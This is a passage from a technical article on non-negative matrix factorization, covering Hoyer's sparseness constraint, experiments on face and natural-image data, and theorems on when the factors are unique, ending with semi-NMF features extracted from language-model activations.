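and then replaces each column by the nearest non-negative vector with the same L₂ as before and the L₁ that gives the required sparseness. The step for H is analogous, except that Hoyer fixes the L₂ of each row at 1, which is harmless because a change of scale in H can be undone in W. The software adjusts the step sizes so that the error falls each time. A factor without a constraint gets Lee and Seung's multiplicative update.

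Finding the nearest vector is the hard part. Suppose the gradient step has produced (3, 2, 1, 1), and the targets are L₁ = 4 and L₂ = √10. Subtracting 0.75 from every entry gives (2.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has the right sum. The vector then moves directly away from (1, 1, 1, 1), the point where all entries are equal, until L₂ is right. This leaves the sum unchanged and gives about (2.85, 1.37, −0.11, −0.11).

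Two entries are now negative, so the algorithm fixes them at zero and subtracts 0.11 from each of the other two to restore the sum. It then repeats the outward move with only the other two, away from (2, 2), and arrives at (3, 1, 0, 0). If another entry had become negative, the algorithm would have repeated these steps.

Each round either finishes or fixes at least one more entry at zero, so n rounds always suffice. In Hoyer's tests, with up to 10,000 entries, the procedure never took more than ten rounds. The vectors with a given L₁ and L₂ do not form a convex set, which makes it harder to prove that such a procedure finds the nearest one. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) contains a proof for an algorithm of this kind, and *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) describes an algorithm whose running time grows linearly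 with n.

### Results on faces and natural images

Hoyer first reran plain NMF on both face sets and confirmed earlier reports that it produces parts from the 1999 faces but holistic basis images from ORL. He then constrained the basis images of the ORL faces to a sparseness of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. As the sparseness rose, the basis images changed from holistic to local, and Hoyer judged the result not very sensitive to the exact level. An image of equally bright pixels on a black background has a sparseness of 0.5 if those pixels cover about a quarter of the picture, and 0.75 if they cover about 7 per cent.

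On the 1999 faces, a basis sparseness of 0.8, slightly above what plain NMF reaches, gave parts much like Lee and Seung's. A basis sparseness of 0.2 gave holistic images. Setting the sparseness of the encodings to 0.8 and leaving W unconstrained also gave whole faces, similar to those of VQ. With 2,429 photographs, an encoding sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to each basis image appearing in equal amounts in about 114 of them and not at all in the rest. If there are 49 basis images, an average face then uses between two and three, so each has to supply much of the face.

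The third experiment used small patches of natural images. Hoyer filtered out the slow changes in brightness and split what remained into two non-negative channels, one for places brighter than their surroundings and one for darker places, roughly as the retina does. Plain NMF represented these patches with round blobs. When he set the sparseness of the encodings to 0.85 and left W unconstrained, the basis images became oriented edges and lines, like the features that cells in the early visual system respond to. Local NMF did not produce these features. The same kind of constraint gave edges from the patches but whole faces from the photographs, so sparse encodings do not necessarily produce parts.

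### Choosing the sparseness

These experiments change what a picture of local basis images can prove, because Hoyer obtained either parts or whole faces from the same 2,429 faces by changing a setting, while keeping every entry of W and H non-negative. *Sparse NMF with Archetypal Regularization* (2021) combines sparseness with a term that keeps the basis images close to the data, and reports 25 basis images of the ORL faces, some of them whole faces and others parts.

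One can reply that a stated assumption is better than an accidental one. Plain NMF also produces some sparseness, but Hoyer says this is a side-effect that the user cannot control. In Lee and Seung's 1999 results, the sparseness happened to be high enough to produce parts, for reasons that are still not fully clear. With Hoyer's method, a user who sets the sparseness to 0.75 can report that value, try 0.5 as well, and let others dispute the choice. This is a good argument for the method, but accepting it means giving up the claim that non-negativity alone finds the parts.

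Hoyer's method can still fail when components differ in sparseness. On Spratling's standard bars, where one bar hides another at a crossing instead of adding to its brightness, plain NMF did poorly, but Hoyer's method with a basis sparseness of 0.5 found an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars from 100 images. Spratling then made 16 × 16 images in which most bars were one pixel wide and two were nine pixels wide. The narrow bars have a sparseness of 0.8 and the wide ones about 0.27, so no single target suits both, and no combination of settings found all the bars. Crossings also hide more of the wide bars, which may partly explain the failure. Across the tests, the method found every bar in every trial with some settings and none with others. Spratling recommends it only to users who know the size or frequency of the components, or who would recognize the components and are prepared to search for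 settings that produce them.

Users know what a nose looks like, so they can check whether NMF has learned one from faces. The lit pixels form connected patches, which the sparseness constraint does not require, and this is some evidence for parts. But neighbouring pixels vary together in almost any photograph, so connected patches need not be noses or mouths. Spratling regards many of them as arbitrary pieces of a larger pattern. Spratling's own alternative to NMF, a neural network trained on the 1999 faces, learned whole-face prototypes instead. Its learning rule favours patterns that recur as a whole, however, so its prototypes depend on built-in assumptions too.

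## When the factors are unique, from 2003 to 2026

Suppose each picture has two pixels and the data are the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2). With r = 2, the basis images (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce both columns exactly. So do (3, 1) and (1, 3), because 5/8 of (3, 1) plus 1/8 of (1, 3) is (2, 1), and the other column follows by symmetry. The two data columns can also serve as their own basis images. All these factorizations have zero error and no negative entries, so they satisfy NMF's criteria equally well, and the result can depend on the starting values.

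If the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are added to the data, only the basis (1, 0), (0, 1) still works, because without subtraction a pixel can be dark only if every basis image used is dark there. A perfect fit can identify the true components only when the factorization is essentially unique, as it is here, meaning that the components can only be reordered and rescaled.

### A cone between the data and the axes

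*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) describes the problem geometrically. A picture with n pixels is a point in n-dimensional space. Since no pixel is negative, the point lies in the positive orthant, the set of points whose coordinates are all zero or more. The non-negative combinations of the basis images form a cone with its tip at the origin, called a simplicial cone if the basis images are linearly independent. Requiring H to be non-negative puts the data inside this cone, and requiring W to be non-negative puts the cone inside the positive orthant. With two pixels, the cone is a wedge. The data columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) span a narrow wedge, the two axes span the widest one allowed, and any wedge that contains the first and lies within the second is a solution.

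Strictly positive data can have a unique factorization when there are fewer basis images than pixels. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a 6 × 6 table that contains no zeros and has only one factorization with r = 3. Donoho and Stodden conclude that strictly positive data always have many factorizations, because one can pull the edges of the orthant slightly inwards without excluding any data, but their argument uses as many basis images as there are pixels.

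### Three rules for finding the parts

Donoho and Stodden then looked for collections of images in which NMF must find the parts. Their collections obey three rules:

- Every image is a non-negative combination of components, each of which is one part in one position, such as a left arm pointing up.
- Each component has a pixel that no other component uses. This is separability.
- The collection contains every combination of positions, so P parts with A positions each give A^P images.

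They proved that for such a collection, only one simplicial cone with r = A × P edges contains the data and lies within the orthant, so NMF recovers the true components.

The proof determines the cone one face at a time. A face of the true cone consists of the images in which one component, say the raised left arm, is absent. The pixel that only that arm lights is dark in all of these images, so the face lies on the boundary of the orthant, and no competing cone can extend beyond it. If the face contains r − 1 linearly independent images, any competing cone must share the whole face. When this holds for all r faces, any competing cone must be the same as the true cone.

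This proof has a gap because the images are less varied than it assumes. Every image shows every part in exactly one position, so with four parts that each have four positions, each face contains only 12 independent images instead of the 15 the proof needs. The smallest case shows that this matters. Let one part occupy pixel 1 or pixel 4, and another part pixel 2 or pixel 3. The four possible images, (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), obey all three rules. Laurberg and colleagues use the same table as an example of a matrix with two factorizations at r = 4, one with the single pixels as basis images and the other with the four images themselves. Those four images are not linearly independent, so the theorem may still hold if the basis images must be independent, but ordinary NMF does not require that.

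The difficulty disappears if parts can be missing from an image. Laurberg and colleagues combined drawings of a man, a dog and the sun in all seven possible ways, including each one alone, and proved that the factorization is unique.

### Swimmer and real faces

Donoho and Stodden tested their theory on Swimmer, a set of 256 images of a stick figure, each 32 × 32 pixels. The figure has a fixed torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels, and each limb takes one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions but left traces of the torso in several of them.

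Simple algebra explains the smearing. Let wᵢ be a basis image and hᵢ the row of H that holds its amounts. For any number k,

$$w_i h_i+w_j h_j=(w_i+k\,w_j)\,h_i+w_j\,(h_j-k\,h_i)$$

Adding k times image j to image i, and using correspondingly less of image j on its own, therefore leaves the product unchanged. The new amounts stay non-negative as long as every picture that uses image i uses at least k times as much of image j. The torso appears in every picture, so it can always be added to a limb image. With only 16 basis images, the torso must be included in the limb images, and any division of it among the four limbs fits perfectly, for example a quarter of it in each of the 16 images.

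Laurberg and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for uniqueness. For every pair of basis images i and j, some picture must use i but not j, and some pixel must be lit in i but dark in j. A basis image that is lit everywhere therefore cannot belong to a unique factorization. This connects uniqueness to parts, but only to a limited extent, because the condition, like Hoyer's measure of sparseness, ignores where the pixels lie.

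Real faces probably break all three of Donoho and Stodden's rules. Light and shadow do not add up the way the limbs in Swimmer do. The 1999 basis images included several versions of the same part in nearby places, and each version may not have a pixel of its own. Lee and Seung's 2,429 photographs were also far too few for complete sampling. Twelve parts in four versions each would give 48 components, close to their 49, but would require about 16.8 million photographs. Skin may also behave like the torso in Swimmer, since every face has it.

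The rules are sufficient but not necessary, so the 1999 factors could be unique even if the rules were broken. Lee and Seung's clipping may have helped make them unique, because its zeros put the photographs on the boundary of the orthant, where the data restrict the cone most. Donoho and Stodden do not discuss the preprocessing, so this is an inference. One could test it by factorizing the faces from many random starts, with and without the clipping, and comparing the basis images among runs that fit equally well.

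### Paatero's rotations

Users of PMF had posed the question of uniqueness before Donoho and Stodden wrote that it appeared "not to have been posed clearly, let alone answered". According to Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Paatero and Tapper conjectured in 1994 that the method's success might depend on uniqueness under realistic conditions.

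A year before Donoho and Stodden's paper, Paatero, Hopke and colleagues asked in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models* (2002) whether a solution is unique and, if not, how widely the solutions vary. In their example, the iron and silicon values of simulated mixtures of soil and basalt lie inside a wedge, like the two-pixel data above. Any pair of source profiles between the edges of the wedge and the axes fits equally well. They call the exchange in the equation above an "elementary rotation" and explain that enough zeros in both factors make every such exchange impossible.

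They wrongly conclude that the solution is then unique. Laurberg and colleagues give a counterexample with the pictures (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). No elementary rotation is possible if the basis images are the three single pixels, yet the pictures themselves are another valid basis. Adding the picture (3, 1, 1), which has no dark pixel, leaves the single pixels as the only valid basis.

Paatero and colleagues acknowledged that much of their advice came from experience rather than exact analysis. Some of that experience was with a problem that theorems about perfect fits don't cover. In real data the factors are "flexible" and can often rotate considerably if the user accepts a slightly worse fit, even when zeros seem to block the rotation. Paatero and colleagues saw no basis for calling one of these solutions the best without outside information.

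### The sufficiently scattered condition

Later theory replaced complete sampling with a condition on how widely the columns of H, or the rows of W, spread within the positive orthant. When r = 3, one can draw this condition by scaling each encoding so that its three amounts sum to one, which makes the encodings points in a triangle. Each corner represents a picture that uses only one basis image. If H is separable, at least one encoding lies at each corner.

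The sufficiently scattered condition asks for less. The region enclosed by the points must contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, and a second requirement excludes cases in which it does so only barely. For general r, the circle becomes a round cone that touches every face of the orthant,

$$\mathcal C=\Bigl\{x\ge 0:\ \textstyle\sum_a x_a\ge\sqrt{r-1}\,\|x\|\Bigr\}$$

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Donoho and Stodden had already proved that no simplicial cone inside the orthant contains this round cone, except the orthant itself.

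The 6 × 6 table without zeros shows how the condition works. Its encodings are (1, α, 0) and the five rearrangements of these numbers, and W is the transpose of H. The six points form a hexagon with two corners on each side of the triangle. If α is below ½, the hexagon is more than large enough to contain the circle. At ½ it only just contains the circle, and a second, upside-down triangle also encloses the points. Laurberg and colleagues likewise found that the factorization is unique for α = 0.1 and 0.3 but not for 0.5 and 0.7. V has no zeros, but a third of the entries of W and H are zero, and those zeros make the factorization unique.

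In plain NMF, this theorem applies only if both factors are sufficiently scattered and r equals the rank of V, the number of its linearly independent columns. According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), both factors are unlikely to be sufficiently scattered in practice, and in imaging W often isn't because it is not sparse. Requiring both factors to be separable is stricter still, and *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) reports that most data sets do not meet that condition.

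The conditions also concern W and H, which are unknown in advance, so a user cannot check them directly on V. Fu and colleagues ran NMF with r = 49 on 13,232 photographs of faces and again obtained parts. This is further evidence that NMF can produce parts, but it does not show that no other set of basis images would fit as well.

### Computing the factors

Even a unique factorization may be hard to find. Stephen Vavasis proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every input unless a very large class of hard problems also has fast algorithms. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) studied the problem for small r in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. For any fixed r, they found an algorithm whose running time is a power of the size of the table, but the exponent grows very quickly with r. They also proved that the exponent must grow roughly in proportion to r, unless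 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, is much easier than computer scientists believe.

Separability removes this obstacle. In a collection of documents, it means that each topic has a word that no other topic uses. The row of V for that word is a multiple of the topic's row in H, and the row for any other word is a non-negative combination of these r rows. An algorithm can therefore find H, up to scale, by picking out the rows of V that are not combinations of the others, and then solve for W. Arora and colleagues proved that this takes time polynomial in n, m and r, and that a version of the algorithm tolerates some noise.

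A fast algorithm can find separable factors, but other factors may also fit the data. In the two-pixel example, if each basis image has its own pixel, the basis images must be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each basis image instead appears alone in some picture, they must be the data columns (2, 1) and (1, 2).

### Sparseness and volume as tie-breakers

Hoyer's sparseness constraint can also make the factorization unique. With two pixels, a sparseness of 1 for the basis images forces (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a sparseness of about 0.36 forces (3, 1) and (1, 3). Any target between about 0.18 and 1 gives a perfect fit and a unique answer, but the answer depends on the target. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes that there are general uniqueness theorems based on sparsity. These theorems help to find the true components only if those components are as sparse as the theorems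 assume.

Minimum-volume NMF chooses the basis images that enclose the data most tightly. It grew out of chemistry and remote sensing, where the columns of W are the spectra of materials such as water or soil. One common form requires each encoding to sum to one and minimizes det(WᵀW), the squared volume that the basis images span. When the encodings in the two-pixel example are scaled to sum to one, the three solutions span areas of 9, 4.5 and 3, so the method selects the solution with the smallest area, whose basis images are the data columns.

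With a preference for a small volume, only the encodings need to be sufficiently scattered for the factors to be unique. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025) set out this result in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* and point out that W does not even have to be non-negative, so the non-negativity of the basis images contributes nothing to uniqueness here.

Noise weakens the guarantee. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, cite earlier work showing that under the ordinary condition, arbitrarily little noise can lead to a solution far from the true components. They prove that the method tolerates noise if the encodings enclose a somewhat larger round cone than that condition requires. The closer this cone is to the ordinary one, the less noise the theorem allows.

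In practice, the user must also choose how much weight to give a small volume relative to a good fit. In *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026) show two ways that minimizing volume can fail. On one aerial scene, it gave water a spectrum with 24 zeros, although water reflects some light at every wavelength. On another, a heavy weight on volume made a whole component vanish. They maximize the volume of H instead. Without noise the two methods are equivalent, but with noise the new one gives sparser encodings. If its volume weight is too heavy, it assigns each pixel to a single material and makes all the groups the same size, so they also propose a variant that allows unequal groups.

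### Neurons and network activations

Most of these theorems say when uniqueness is certain, but not when it fails. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a related model of neural activity. Several hidden sources s, such as an animal's position and the reward it expects, combine linearly into an input x = As. A network turns x into non-negative activities z and must reconstruct x from them exactly. The weights can have either sign, and the network minimizes

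$$\langle\|z\|^2\rangle+\lambda\bigl(\|W_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2\bigr)$$

where the first term is the average energy cost of activity and the second is the cost of the input and output weights.

Suppose the values of two sources are plotted against each other. If the region that the data enclose contains a certain ellipse and touches it only along the axes, every neuron in the best solution responds to at most one source. Otherwise, some neurons mix sources. Two sources that vary independently fill a rectangle and tend to meet this condition, but sources whose extreme values never occur together leave corners empty and may not meet it. The ellipse also depends on A, so the same sources can meet the condition or not depending on how they combine in the input.

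Dorrell and colleagues do not test Lee and Seung's 1999 proposal that non-negative firing rates help the brain to learn parts, but their theorem supports the idea that non-negativity can give individual neurons separate meanings, without requiring synapses of fixed sign. Non-negative firing rates are not enough, however, because the result also depends on energy use and on how the sources vary, and the sources need not be parts of objects.

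Their model is a form of semi-NMF, in which only one factor has to be non-negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to activations inside the language models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The resulting features steered the models' text towards chosen concepts better than features from sparse autoencoders, the more common method, and detected concepts about as well. These tests measured how useful the features were, but not whether they were unique. Non-negative amounts alone cannot make the features unique, because once W may contain negative numbers, one can widen the cone around the data without limit. Shafran and colleagues also keep only the largest entries of each feature, which narrows the possible solutions but does not by itself guarantee a unique one.
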